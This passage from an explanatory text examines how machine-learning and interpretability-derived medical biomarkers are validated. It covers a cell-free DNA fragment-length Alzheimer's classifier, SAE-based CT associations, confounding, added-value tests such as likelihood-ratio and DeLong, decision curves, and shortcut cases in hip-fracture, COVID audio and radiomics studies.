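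A model's negative results can become less reliable in new patients even if its AUC holds up. *Pairwise external validation of plasma biomarker based machine learning models* tested models that use blood markers to predict amyloid on a brain scan. When the models were applied to a different Alzheimer's cohort, they still ranked people about as well, but their negative predictive value, the share of people with a negative result who really are free of amyloid, fell from 0.831 to 0.644. About 36% of negative results were therefore wrong, up from about 17%. This can happen, for example, when everyone's scores are lower in the new cohort, which leaves the AUC unchanged but puts more people with amyloid below the old cut-off.

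### An Alzheimer's blood test based on DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. A spool holds about 147 DNA letters, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next spool, so fragments are typically about 167 letters long. Cells also attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, in patterns that differ between cell types.

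The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a foundation model for such data. The largest version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each a DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The team kept the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Another network combined the fragment embeddings into one embedding per region, and the region embeddings into one per person.

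Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the two companies looked for the signals behind the classifier's decisions:

1. They trained probes on the embeddings of single fragments. The probes could read off methylation and fragment length accurately, but did less well at telling where in the genome a fragment came from.
2. They trained an SAE on the last layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly the classifier's output depends on each feature. Nine SAE features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
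3. They defined seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. Computing each one for 354 regions gave 2,478 candidate features.
4. They drew 100 random samples, with repeats, from the 81 people and selected features on each. Eleven features came up in at least 90 of the 100 samples.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to those 11 features and tested it on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

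Fragment length was a surprise because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation. Researchers already use fragment lengths to detect cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

The final classifier contains no SAE features. The SAE guided the choice of the classifier's 11 features, but these are ordinary measurements that a laboratory could compute without Pleiades. The external test therefore tests the idea that fragment length matters, and provides little evidence about whether SAE features themselves transfer.

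The 90% rule gives less protection than it may seem against features that work by chance. Each random sample contains about 63% of the 81 people, so a feature that separates the full group by chance will probably separate most of the samples too. The results on the 25 people from OPTIMA are therefore much more informative than the strong performance on the training set.

### What 25 people can show

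Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to two kinds of feature from earlier research. Methylation features describe how many methyl groups the fragments from a region have. Cell-type features estimate what percentage of those fragments came from a given type of cell. These are the results on the OPTIMA cohort:

| Features | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
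| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so there is some evidence that its signal carries over to new patients. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, a classifier that guessed at random would reach 0.78 only about 1% of the time. The team had also chosen fragment length before this test, by studying Pleiades, so the result is less likely to be due to chance than if they had tried many kinds of feature and reported the best.

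The evidence that fragment length transfers better than the other two is weaker. Its interval overlaps widely with theirs. The difference of 0.23 between the AUCs for fragment length and methylation has an interval of −0.09 to 0.55, using the formula for paired AUCs applied to the brain scans and assuming the errors of the two AUCs are uncorrelated. The difference is statistically significant only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5, and it may well be lower because fragment length and methylation are quite different measurements.

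Goodfire also concludes that the other features add information beyond fragment length, because including them raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.84. This is possible, since a feature that predicts nothing alone can still help in combination. But with 12 sick and 13 healthy people, the AUC is based on only 156 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, and each sick person appears in 13 of them. Moving one sick person from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 0.08, more than the 0.06 gain.

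The poor result for methylation applies to simple statistics for each region, and a more elaborate model might do better. *MethConvTransformer* (2026) reports that methylation signatures vary substantially between tissues and studies, so its network also takes tissue type and the person's characteristics as inputs. The blood study did not add such inputs to its methylation features.

The team tested the classifier on a Parkinson's dataset to check whether it had learned a general sign of brain disease. Its AUC was 0.51 (0.41–0.62), so it doesn't seem to respond to every kind of neurodegeneration. However, the AUC might also be this low because something about the laboratory work in that dataset disrupted the features. A stronger test would be to process samples from Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people together and check that the classifier singles out the Alzheimer's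 patients.

### The missing baselines

We would need the Pleiades classifier's score on the same 25 people to know whether 11 features match or beat the full model. The text of Goodfire's post doesn't include that score. The abstract of *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's but doesn't include a score either.

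Second-hand reports give numbers, but too little detail to fill the gap. The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* puts the full model's AUC at about 0.82 to 0.83 without saying which people it was measured on. If it comes from cross-validation on the original 81 people, comparing it with 0.84 on 25 other people tells us very little. The trade magazine GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when the model is combined with protein markers, but doesn't define success.

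Four simpler baselines are also missing from the text of the post: age, batch, overall fragment length, and random features of equal number.

*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* found in a study of 1,446 people that the sizes of cell-free DNA fragments change with age. Patients and healthy people in the Oxford cohort had similar ages, so the classifier was unlikely to learn age as a substitute for disease. But its features could still vary with age, so an age difference between the sick and healthy people in OPTIMA could raise or lower the AUC. Predicting the diagnosis of the 25 people from age alone would show how large this effect could be.

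Batch effects are differences caused by when and how a laboratory handled the samples. The team tried to limit them by replacing each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose three regions have median lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If rough handling shortens every fragment by 5 letters, the medians become 155, 160 and 165, but the ranks remain 1, 2 and 3. Ranks don't help if handling affects some regions more than others. A classifier given only each sample's date and batch would directly check whether batch effects could explain the results.

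According to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*, the Pleiades researchers seem to have made a related check by comparing human DNA with quality-control DNA to see which carries a clinically relevant signal. If laboratories add the same control DNA to every sample, it can't contain information about the disease, so any diagnostic signal in it must come from processing. But the check was on the full model, and it would miss anything that happened to the blood before the control DNA was added.

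Ranking fragment lengths within each person also removes information about whether that person's fragments are short overall. The classifier can use only how short they are in each region compared with the person's other regions. A baseline that uses each person's median fragment length would show whether this regional detail is necessary. If the median alone reached 0.78, a much simpler test would be enough, but differences in handling would affect it more.

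The methylation and cell-type classifiers partly make up for the missing random baseline. They went through the same selection procedure and scored close to 0.5, so the procedure doesn't produce a high external AUC from just any features. But they can't show whether the 11 chosen regions predict better than randomly chosen ones. One could test this by drawing 11 length features at random many times and fitting a classifier to each set. The result would also help interpret the team's finding that genes with plausible links to Alzheimer's lie near the informative regions. All 354 candidate regions come from cell types that the team considered relevant to the disease, so randomly chosen regions might lie near such genes too.

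Goodfire's stated limitations include the small sample from a limited demographic and geographic setting, and the possibility that fragment length predicts the diagnosis because it correlates with confounders. On a companion page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire says that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. Neither this validation nor any detailed independent criticism seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference abstract about Pleiades, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but no Alzheimer's result. GEN describes a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 British sites, which might eventually provide enough patients for a better test.

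### Thousands of associations at several hospitals

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied far more patients. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory values from 14,652 people, which gave 4,285 features: 343 from scans, 3,315 from reports and 627 from laboratory values. They tested whether each feature predicts any of 141 diseases appearing one to four years after the scan.

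That makes 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 tests, so by chance alone about 30,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold. To prevent this, the researchers divided 0.05 by the number of tests and accepted only *p*-values below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They found 4,463 associations in which a higher feature value meant a higher risk. These involved 397 features, which they kept and call concepts. They then applied the SAEs, without retraining them, to three groups of new patients:

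| Cohort | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| First external site | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Second external site, in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The team ran fewer tests at the second external site. Under a third of the patients there had any laboratory results, so the team left out the laboratory features.

The replication rate was higher at the first external site than in the internal test, even though the internal patients should resemble the original ones more closely. Holland and colleagues attribute this to the larger cohort. For example, if 2% of patients develop a disease and each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature raises the odds of the disease by 30%, the expected result with 3,667 patients is 2.2 standard errors above zero, which has only about an even chance of counting as a replication.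 With 17,224 patients, it is 4.8 standard errors above zero and almost certain to count. The replication rate therefore depends on cohort size as well as on how well the features transfer.

A failure to replicate can also come from the labels. A feature for metastatic cancer had 32 significant associations. About 80% of them replicated in each of the first two cohorts, but none did at the second external site. The researchers suspect differences in how hospitals record diagnoses, since metastatic cancer should be about as dangerous in another state.

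The team also tested whether a few features improve on markers from published research. For 21 diseases, an AI agent screened 342,647 papers and found 411 markers that the researchers could compute from their own data. For each disease, they fitted one model to the published markers and another to the same markers plus ten Glyph concepts. The average AUC rose by 0.025, from 0.749 to 0.774, which is the reported relative gain of 3.34%. The test patients came from the internal cohort and the first external site combined, so the gain was not measured on external patients alone.

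The gains varied by disease. The AUC rose from 0.824 to 0.854 for one type of heart failure and from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis. For Alzheimer's disease it rose only from 0.840 to 0.842, which was not statistically significant. These results don't conflict with the fragment-length result, because abdominal scans and routine laboratory values are very different data from DNA fragments.

Ten extra features of another kind might have helped just as much. Replication rates provide a partial check. When the researchers chose the top ten features of each kind on the original patients, the associations replicated in other patients 64.8% of the time for Glyph concepts, 54.8% for features based on diagnosis codes in the patients' records, and 41.2% for published markers. The difference between Glyph concepts and diagnosis-code features was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.062).

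Holland and colleagues report that the full set of 4,285 SAE features preserves most of the embeddings' variance and predictive performance. The comparison with published markers tests those markers only with and without ten concepts, so it doesn't show whether those ten transfer better than the embeddings would. The choice of diseases also favoured the features, because the team picked the 141 that the embeddings predicted best.

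### Why a replicated association can still be confounded

An external cohort can expose a confounder only if the confounder's effect differs between sites. Confounding from how long blood samples are left standing is local, so it disappears at a hospital that handles samples differently. Much confounding, however, comes from biology or from medical practice that is similar everywhere, so an external cohort won't expose it.

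Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, can cause both ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and liver cancer. Suppose that 40% of people with cirrhosis have ascites and 10% develop liver cancer, compared with 2% and 0.5% of everyone else. Suppose also that ascites has no connection to cancer among people with cirrhosis, or among people without it. Three hospitals with different shares of cirrhosis would then find:

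| Patients with cirrhosis | Cancer risk with ascites | Cancer risk without ascites |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 1.8% |

Ascites predicts cancer at every hospital, and a study of any size would replicate the association. That doesn't mean ascites contributes to cancer, or that it adds information about a patient who is known to have cirrhosis. Ascites is still useful for a prediction that doesn't use cirrhosis.

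Holland and colleagues looked for this kind of confounding with double machine learning. In its usual form, one model predicts the disease from the confounders and a second model predicts the feature from them. The researcher then checks whether the two models' errors are related. In the example, both models would use cirrhosis, and the errors in predicting ascites would be unrelated to the errors in predicting cancer.

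The team adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use and smoking, as well as the ten most strongly associated concepts from the other types of data. After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant among the original patients. That is far below the replication rates, which suggests that many associations replicate because the same confounders are present at every site. Some may also have lost significance because adjustment makes the estimates less precise.

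The feature for ascites lost 54 of its 68 associations, including nine of its ten links to liver disease. A feature for cirrhosis and the swollen veins it causes kept six of its nine. One would expect this pattern if ascites predicts liver disease mostly because it indicates cirrhosis.

Clinical habits can cause the same problem. Two of the features describe abnormal electrocardiograms, and Holland and colleagues caution that these may predict heart disease because doctors order the test when they already suspect it, as they do at hospitals everywhere. The concepts had names, so the researchers excluded those that mainly reflect how much care a patient receives, such as one for pacemakers, before comparing their features with the published markers.

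The feature with the most associations, however, has no clear name. It comes from the CT scans and predicts 96 of the 141 diseases. Of these associations, 93 replicated at the first external site and 52 survived adjustment. The researchers call it an uncharacterised pattern around the liver and bile ducts. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal, but this didn't explain its link to later disease. It may be a new sign of poor health or reflect a confounder that nobody has identified, and either could replicate well.

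Adjustment only removes the influence of measured confounders. It can also hide a real effect if a feature raises the risk of a disease by causing a second condition and the analysis adjusts for that condition. The team tried to avoid adjusting for such conditions by excluding concepts above a certain correlation with the feature, but reports that the results were sensitive to the threshold.

The published results don't include a comparable adjustment for the 11 fragment-length features. Testing on OPTIMA could expose a quirk of the Oxford samples, but if age or general frailty affects fragment length similarly in both cohorts, the AUC of 0.78 would include that effect. Separating it from the effect of Alzheimer's would require a model that already includes age and frailty, and considerably more than 25 people.

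## Added value over known clinical variables

A doctor who orders a scan or a blood test already knows the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and often suspects a particular disease. A new feature helps that doctor only if it improves on predictions made from this information. The circumstances of the examination can also be predictive. If a hospital X-rays emergency patients on one machine and routine patients on another, knowing which machine was used helps predict a patient's risk, even without the image.

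### The three-model design

The usual test for added value is to fit three models to the same patients, one using the known variables, one using the new features, and one using both. The added value is the combined model's score minus that of the known-variables model. This is the clinical counterpart of conditional probing. The model using only the new features can score well even when the added value is zero.

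Take 200 patients, half of them old and half young. Suppose that 80% of the old and 20% of the young have a disease. A new marker is present in 90% of the old and 10% of the young, whether or not they are sick:

| Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Old, marker present | 72 | 18 |
| Old, marker absent | 8 | 2 |
| Young, marker present | 2 | 8 |
| Young, marker absent | 18 | 72 |

The marker is present in 74 of the 100 sick patients and 26 of the 100 healthy ones, so it has an AUC of 0.74 on its own. Age has an AUC of 0.80. A model with both also has an AUC of 0.80, because the risk is 80% for old patients and 20% for young ones, whether or not they have the marker.

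A doctor who doesn't know that the marker only reflects age might count age twice. An old patient's odds of disease are 4 to 1, or a risk of 80%, whether or not the marker is present. But the marker is 74/26 = 2.8 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, so a doctor who treats it as independent evidence would raise the odds to about 11 to 1, or a risk of 92%.

### The likelihood-ratio test

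Two models are nested if the larger one contains all the variables of the smaller one. For nested regressions, the standard test compares their log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood ℓ is the sum, over all patients, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the patient's true diagnosis. The test statistic is

LR = 2(ℓ_both − ℓ_known)

If the new features add nothing, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are new features. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time for one feature, and 18.3 for ten. In the example:

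| Model | Log-likelihood | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No variables | −138.6 | 0.50 |
| Marker | −114.6 | 0.74 |
| Age | −100.1 | 0.80 |
| Age and marker | −100.1 | 0.80 |

Compared with no variables, the marker has an LR of 48, which is overwhelming evidence that it predicts the disease. Added to age, it has an LR of 0. (In a real sample, chance would make the second value slightly positive.)

The test is valid only if the researchers chose the features before seeing these patients' diagnoses. It also doesn't apply to random forests or to regressions with a penalty on large weights. For those models, researchers usually compare AUCs on new patients.

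### The DeLong test

The DeLong test compares two AUCs measured on the same patients. It estimates the correlation between them from the data. That correlation was missing from the comparison of brain-scan features with principal components.

1. For each sick patient, compute the share of healthy patients who score lower. For each healthy patient, compute the share of sick patients who score higher.
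2. Do this for both models and take the difference for each patient.
3. Divide the variance of the differences among the sick by the number of sick patients, and do the same for the healthy. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference in AUC.

We can try this on the six patients from the earlier AUC example. One model gave the sick patients 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, for an AUC of 7/9. Suppose a second model changes only the 0.6, raising it to 0.8, for an AUC of 8/9. The differences in each patient's share of correctly ranked pairs are 0, 1/3 and 0 for the sick and 1/3, 0 and 0 for the healthy. Each group has a variance of 1/27, so the standard error is √(1/81 + 1/81) = 0.16. The gain of 0.11 is 0.7 standard errors, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

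An unpaired version of the test compares AUCs from different groups of patients. Neither version works well for nested models scored on their own training data. When the new features add almost nothing, the two models rank patients almost identically, and the usual approximation for the test statistic is no longer accurate. The likelihood-ratio test is the better choice for such models.

### Decision curves

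A higher AUC doesn't necessarily change what a doctor does. Decision-curve analysis starts from the risk *p* at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a risk of one third accepts two unnecessary treatments for each sick patient treated, so an unnecessary treatment counts half as much as a correct one. In general, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives the net benefit per patient:

net benefit = (sick patients treated − healthy patients treated × *p*/(1 − *p*)) / all patients

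With *p* = 1/3, using the age model means treating 80 sick and 20 healthy patients, for a net benefit of (80 − 10)/200 = 0.35. Adding the marker to age leaves the net benefit at 0.35, compared with 0.305 for the marker alone and 0.25 for treating everyone. With *p* = 10%, using any of the models means treating everyone, because even the young have a risk of 20%. The net benefits are therefore all 0.44, and the difference in AUC between age and the marker has no practical effect.

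A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of *p*, so readers can check whether the combined model does better at the risk levels where doctors make decisions.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

The best-known example of a model that relied on hospital routine comes from *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). The study used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of them with a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The team reduced these to ten principal components and fitted a logistic regression.

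The team compared the X-rays with two sets of recorded variables. The patient variables were age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall. The hospital-process variables included the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The team used only those known when the X-ray was taken.

| Predictors | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |
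| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Process variables | 0.89 | 0.87–0.91 |
| X-ray and patient variables | 0.86 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.87 | 0.85–0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |

The process variables predicted fractures much better than the X-ray did, and adding the X-ray to them gave no improvement (*p* = 0.97 in a paired DeLong test). The process variables probably do well because doctors who suspect a fracture send patients to particular departments and mark the order as urgent.

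Some of this information is in the X-ray itself. The same kind of model identified the scanner from the image with an AUC of 1.00 and the priority of the order with an AUC of 0.79. The scanner was also the largest source of variation between the images.

However, the X-ray raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86 when the baseline contained only patient variables. Researchers using that baseline would have concluded that the image adds value, and it does for a doctor who has only those variables. But some or all of the gain could come from the scanner and the urgency of the order, which the doctor could look up without a neural network.

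Adding the X-ray to a baseline with both patient and process variables also seems to help, raising the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. But that baseline did worse than the process variables alone, although it had more information, so the researchers may not have fitted it as well. Compared with the process variables alone, the X-ray and patient variables together add only 0.02 to the AUC.

Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the X-ray model's risk score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounts for their overlap. Double counting therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, but the combination still outperformed the patient variables alone.

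### Matched test sets

The team also tested the X-ray model on matched groups of patients with and without fractures. They built three test sets by pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with the most similar one that didn't. They matched on age and sex in the first set, on all patient variables in the second, and on both patient and process variables in the third. Each set had a little over 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures.

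| Test set | AUC of the X-ray model |
|---|---|
| All test X-rays | 0.78 |
| Controls picked at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last AUC has an interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have been no better than chance at detecting fractures among similar patients. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

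This looks inconsistent with the result that adding the X-ray to a model with patient and process variables raised its AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. Apart from the doubts about that baseline, one reason for the difference is that matching changes the patients but not the model. The X-ray model had learned the weights for its ten numbers from patients whose fractures were associated with a certain scanner or an urgent order, and it kept those weights on the matched test set. A combined model can learn new weights, which may use information about fractures that the known variables lack.

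A matched AUC also can't show how much a feature would improve predictions in ordinary practice. Suppose a marker has an AUC of 0.70 among patients matched on the known variables. If the marker and the known variables are normally distributed and unrelated among the sick and among the healthy, the squares of their separations add up, as in the example with the two blood measurements:

| AUC of known variables | AUC with the marker added | Gain |
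|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The marker is equally informative in every row, but the gain depends heavily on the baseline. A matched test is therefore better for finding out what a model has learned, and the three-model design is better for deciding whether to use it.

The hip-fracture result comes from one rather weak model, which received images of only 299 × 299 pixels and learned from 572 X-rays with fractures. A thin fracture line could easily have been lost in the reduction to ten components. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, which first zooms in on the hip joint and keeps much more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the matched test sets, although they had fewer variables to match on. A network can learn to detect the fractures themselves,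 and matching helps identify networks that do.

### Brain scans and their metadata

Some more recent studies include such a baseline from the start. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) trained a network on routine hospital scans from 11,015 patients and tested it on 6,662 others, mostly from different hospitals. The network can combine up to 14 scans of one patient with age, sex and ethnicity. It was also trained to remove information about confounders, such as age and scan type, from its image embeddings.

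For comparison, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on age, sex, ethnicity and the technical details of the scan, such as its type and slice thickness, but not on the images. These details can hint at the diagnosis because, for example, memory clinics often order PET scans. The network's AUC was higher than the forest's by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.154 for vascular dementia.

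The gains are large, but the design doesn't fully isolate what the images contribute. The network received several scans at once, while the forest classified each scan separately. The reported gains were also measured only on the scans on which the network was confident. The external data included only nine patients with Pick's disease, and by the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.82 based on so few patients has a margin of error of about ±0.17.

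The forest may also have been a weak baseline. The network's AUC for Pick's disease was 0.82, so the forest's must have been about 0.60. In the external data, patients with Pick's disease were 69.7 years old on average, and people without dementia were 42.2. If ages were roughly normally distributed with the reported standard deviations, age alone would separate these two groups with an AUC of about 0.95. Either the forest had a harder task, such as distinguishing patients of similar age, or it made poor use of age. If it made poor use of age, a better baseline would eliminate much of the network's gain.

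### Chest muscles and a baseline near chance

The study of chest muscles and diabetes, *Interpretable hybrid deep learning features of pectoralis on low-dose chest CT*, reports all three models. The researchers trained them at one hospital and tested them on 140 people from another, with these results:

| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking | 0.513 | 0.411–0.608 |
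| Imaging features | 0.746 | 0.675–0.817 |
| Both | 0.735 | 0.665–0.806 |

The gain over the clinical variables is 0.222. The study doesn't test this difference, since its DeLong tests compare the other two models with the imaging model.

A clinical baseline of 0.513 is surprisingly low because older and heavier people have a higher risk of diabetes. Age added little here because people with diabetes in the external group were on average only one year older than the others (55.2 versus 54.2), which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54. All participants were between 45 and 70, and such a narrow range weakens any effect of age.

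It's harder to tell why body mass index didn't help because the study doesn't report the participants' values. People who already had a diagnosis counted as diabetic, and some of them may have lost weight since. The clinical model may also have learned patterns that held only at the first hospital. Something similar happened to the model that used only simple muscle measurements, such as density and area. Its AUC fell from 0.824 in training to 0.515 at the second hospital.

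The baseline AUC is so close to 0.5 that the study belongs in the first row of the table of gains above. Almost any feature that predicts diabetes will seem to add its full value. If a clinical model that included waist size and family history had an AUC of 0.80, the same images might add 0.05 or less.

The paper also argues that the imaging features capture more than age or body fat, because adding the clinical variables to them didn't improve the AUC. But the clinical variables alone had an AUC of 0.513, so they would be unlikely to improve any model, whatever the imaging features measure.

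The clinical model's reported sensitivity, the share of people with diabetes it detected, is 0.457, which is impossible for the external group. That group had 45 people with diabetes, so detecting 20 would give 0.444 and detecting 21 would give 0.467. The published figures for the clinical model would fit 70 people with diabetes and 70 without, those for the imaging model 94 and 84, and those for the combined model 104 and 95. The researchers may have resampled the data to balance the groups. If so, the three models may not have been tested on the same people, and the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

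Most of the imaging model's performance also comes from features without a clear meaning. The model uses two named measurements of muscle density and five features from a neural network. The network features alone had an AUC of 0.722, which was not significantly different from the full model's 0.746. So even if the images add value, there is little evidence that the interpretable features do.

### COVID-19 in a recorded sentence

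During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers with positive results, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England with a known PCR result, including 23,514 who tested positive.

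The best classifier, which used a single spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846 when the data were split randomly into training and test sets. Its AUC was 0.619 on a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on age, gender, symptoms and how they joined the study. Training on matched data raised this only to 0.635.

The difference comes largely from how people entered the study. Many of the infected participants had taken a test because they felt ill, while many of the uninfected ones came from a random survey of the population. As a result, 96% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of uninfected participants. Predicting infection only from whether a person has any symptoms would give an AUC of 0.85 in this group, about the same as the audio classifier. The AUC would be 0.73 in a more typical population and 0.50 in the matched group.

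Coppock and colleagues then compared all three models on a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and demographics | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

The audio classifier alone did worse than the questionnaire, which supports the paper's title. But adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.030 (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), so audio did add some information, though part of it may come from unmeasured confounders such as the recording environment.

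To judge whether such a gain matters, Coppock and colleagues estimated how many infections each test would prevent. In the simplest version of their formula, an infected person who isolates prevents *R* infections, and every isolation has a cost *ε*, expressed in the same unit. If a share *π* of the population is infected, the expected benefit per test is

*π*(*R* − *ε*) × sensitivity − (1 − *π*)*ε* × (1 − specificity)

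Here specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Apart from a constant factor, this is the net benefit of a doctor acting when the risk exceeds *ε*/*R*.

The question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80. In a population where 2% are infected and *R* is 1, using it to decide whom to isolate has a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 people, if isolating one person is counted as being as harmful as 0.02 infections. If isolating one person is counted as being as harmful as 0.2 infections, the result is a net loss equivalent to about 29 infections per 1,000 people, and it would be better not to isolate anyone based on the question. In the study's own comparison, adding audio to the questionnaire significantly increased AUC, but the combined test was better only under some assumptions, and the questionnaire alone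 was better under others.

### A signature that measured tumour volume

A set of features can also duplicate a known variable without anyone noticing. In 2014, Aerts and colleagues published a radiomic signature that predicts cancer patients' survival from four measurements of the tumour on a CT scan. They chose these from 440 candidates to represent the tumour's brightness, shape and texture. The signature became one of the best-known results in radiomics, and later studies confirmed it in other groups of patients.

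In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch, McIntosh and colleagues refitted the model and tested it on patients with head and neck cancer. It had a c-index of 0.64. (The c-index is a version of the AUC for survival times. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first.) The c-index was still 0.64 after they shuffled the voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, which destroys all texture. Tumour volume alone also had a c-index of 0.64.

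Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, explain how this happened. The shuffling preserved the tumour's outline and therefore its volume. The brightness feature, energy, is the sum of the squared brightness of all voxels in the tumour, so it doubles if a tumour has twice as many voxels of the same brightness. Three of the four features had correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 with volume. The original selection had favoured features that, like volume, were stable between scans and predicted survival.

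This also explains why the signature worked at so many hospitals. Larger tumours are more dangerous everywhere, so external validation could not reveal that the signature relied on tumour volume. Detecting this requires a comparison with a model that uses only volume. Welch and colleagues recommend testing new radiomic features against accepted clinical factors.

The signature may still add a little to volume. According to Putz and Fietkau, Aerts and colleagues found that adding it to volume raised the c-index in three external groups, from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68. Welch and colleagues computed the features with different software, which may have changed their values. The shape feature, compactness, was only weakly correlated with volume and predicted survival independently of it.

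Researchers can also remove radiomic features' dependence on tumor size before building a signature. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* did this for kidney cancer. The resulting signature still separated patients into two groups with different survival, so radiomic features can carry prognostic information beyond volume.

### When the known variable is caused by the disease

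One objection to these comparisons is that some of the known variables are effects of the disease. COVID-19 causes coughing, which changes how a person sounds. Matching on cough therefore removes part of the signal that an audio classifier should detect. A classifier that recognised coughs perfectly would have an AUC of 0.50 in the matched group, even though it detects a real effect of the infection.

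The objection is correct if the question is whether the disease has audible effects, but it is weaker if the question is whether audio adds information beyond known clinical variables. Detecting a cough from a recording doesn't help if the person can report it. Coppock and colleagues give this as one reason for matching on symptoms. The other reason is that symptoms influenced who joined the study, which made the link between symptoms and infection much stronger than in the general population.

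The hip-fracture study is open to the same objection, because a fracture causes pain and a suspected fracture leads to an urgent order. But matching there changed only which patients without fractures were included. The fractures were just as visible, so a model that could detect them should have kept much of its accuracy, as the Australian model did. The task may still have become somewhat harder, because the new comparison patients probably included more people with other injuries.

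Adjusting for an effect of the disease can also create an association. Suppose that flu and COVID-19 occur independently and both cause coughing. Among people who cough, those with flu are less likely to have COVID-19, because the flu already explains the cough. A feature that detects flu would help to predict COVID-19 once cough is in the model. The gain is real for a doctor who sees coughing patients, but the feature is not a sign of COVID-19.

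The right baseline variables therefore depend on how doctors would use the new test. If they would use it alongside other information, the baseline should include everything they know at that point, even effects of the disease, and nothing they learn later. If the test would replace an existing one, its score alone should be compared with the existing test's. For example, if a blood test is meant to help diagnose patients who already have memory problems, the baseline should include a memory test. If the blood test is meant to replace the memory test, adjusting for the memory score could hide the signal that makes the blood test useful. If the blood test is meant to find Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, the study needs to follow people whose memory is still normal for long enough to see who develops the disease.

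## How shortcut features are detected

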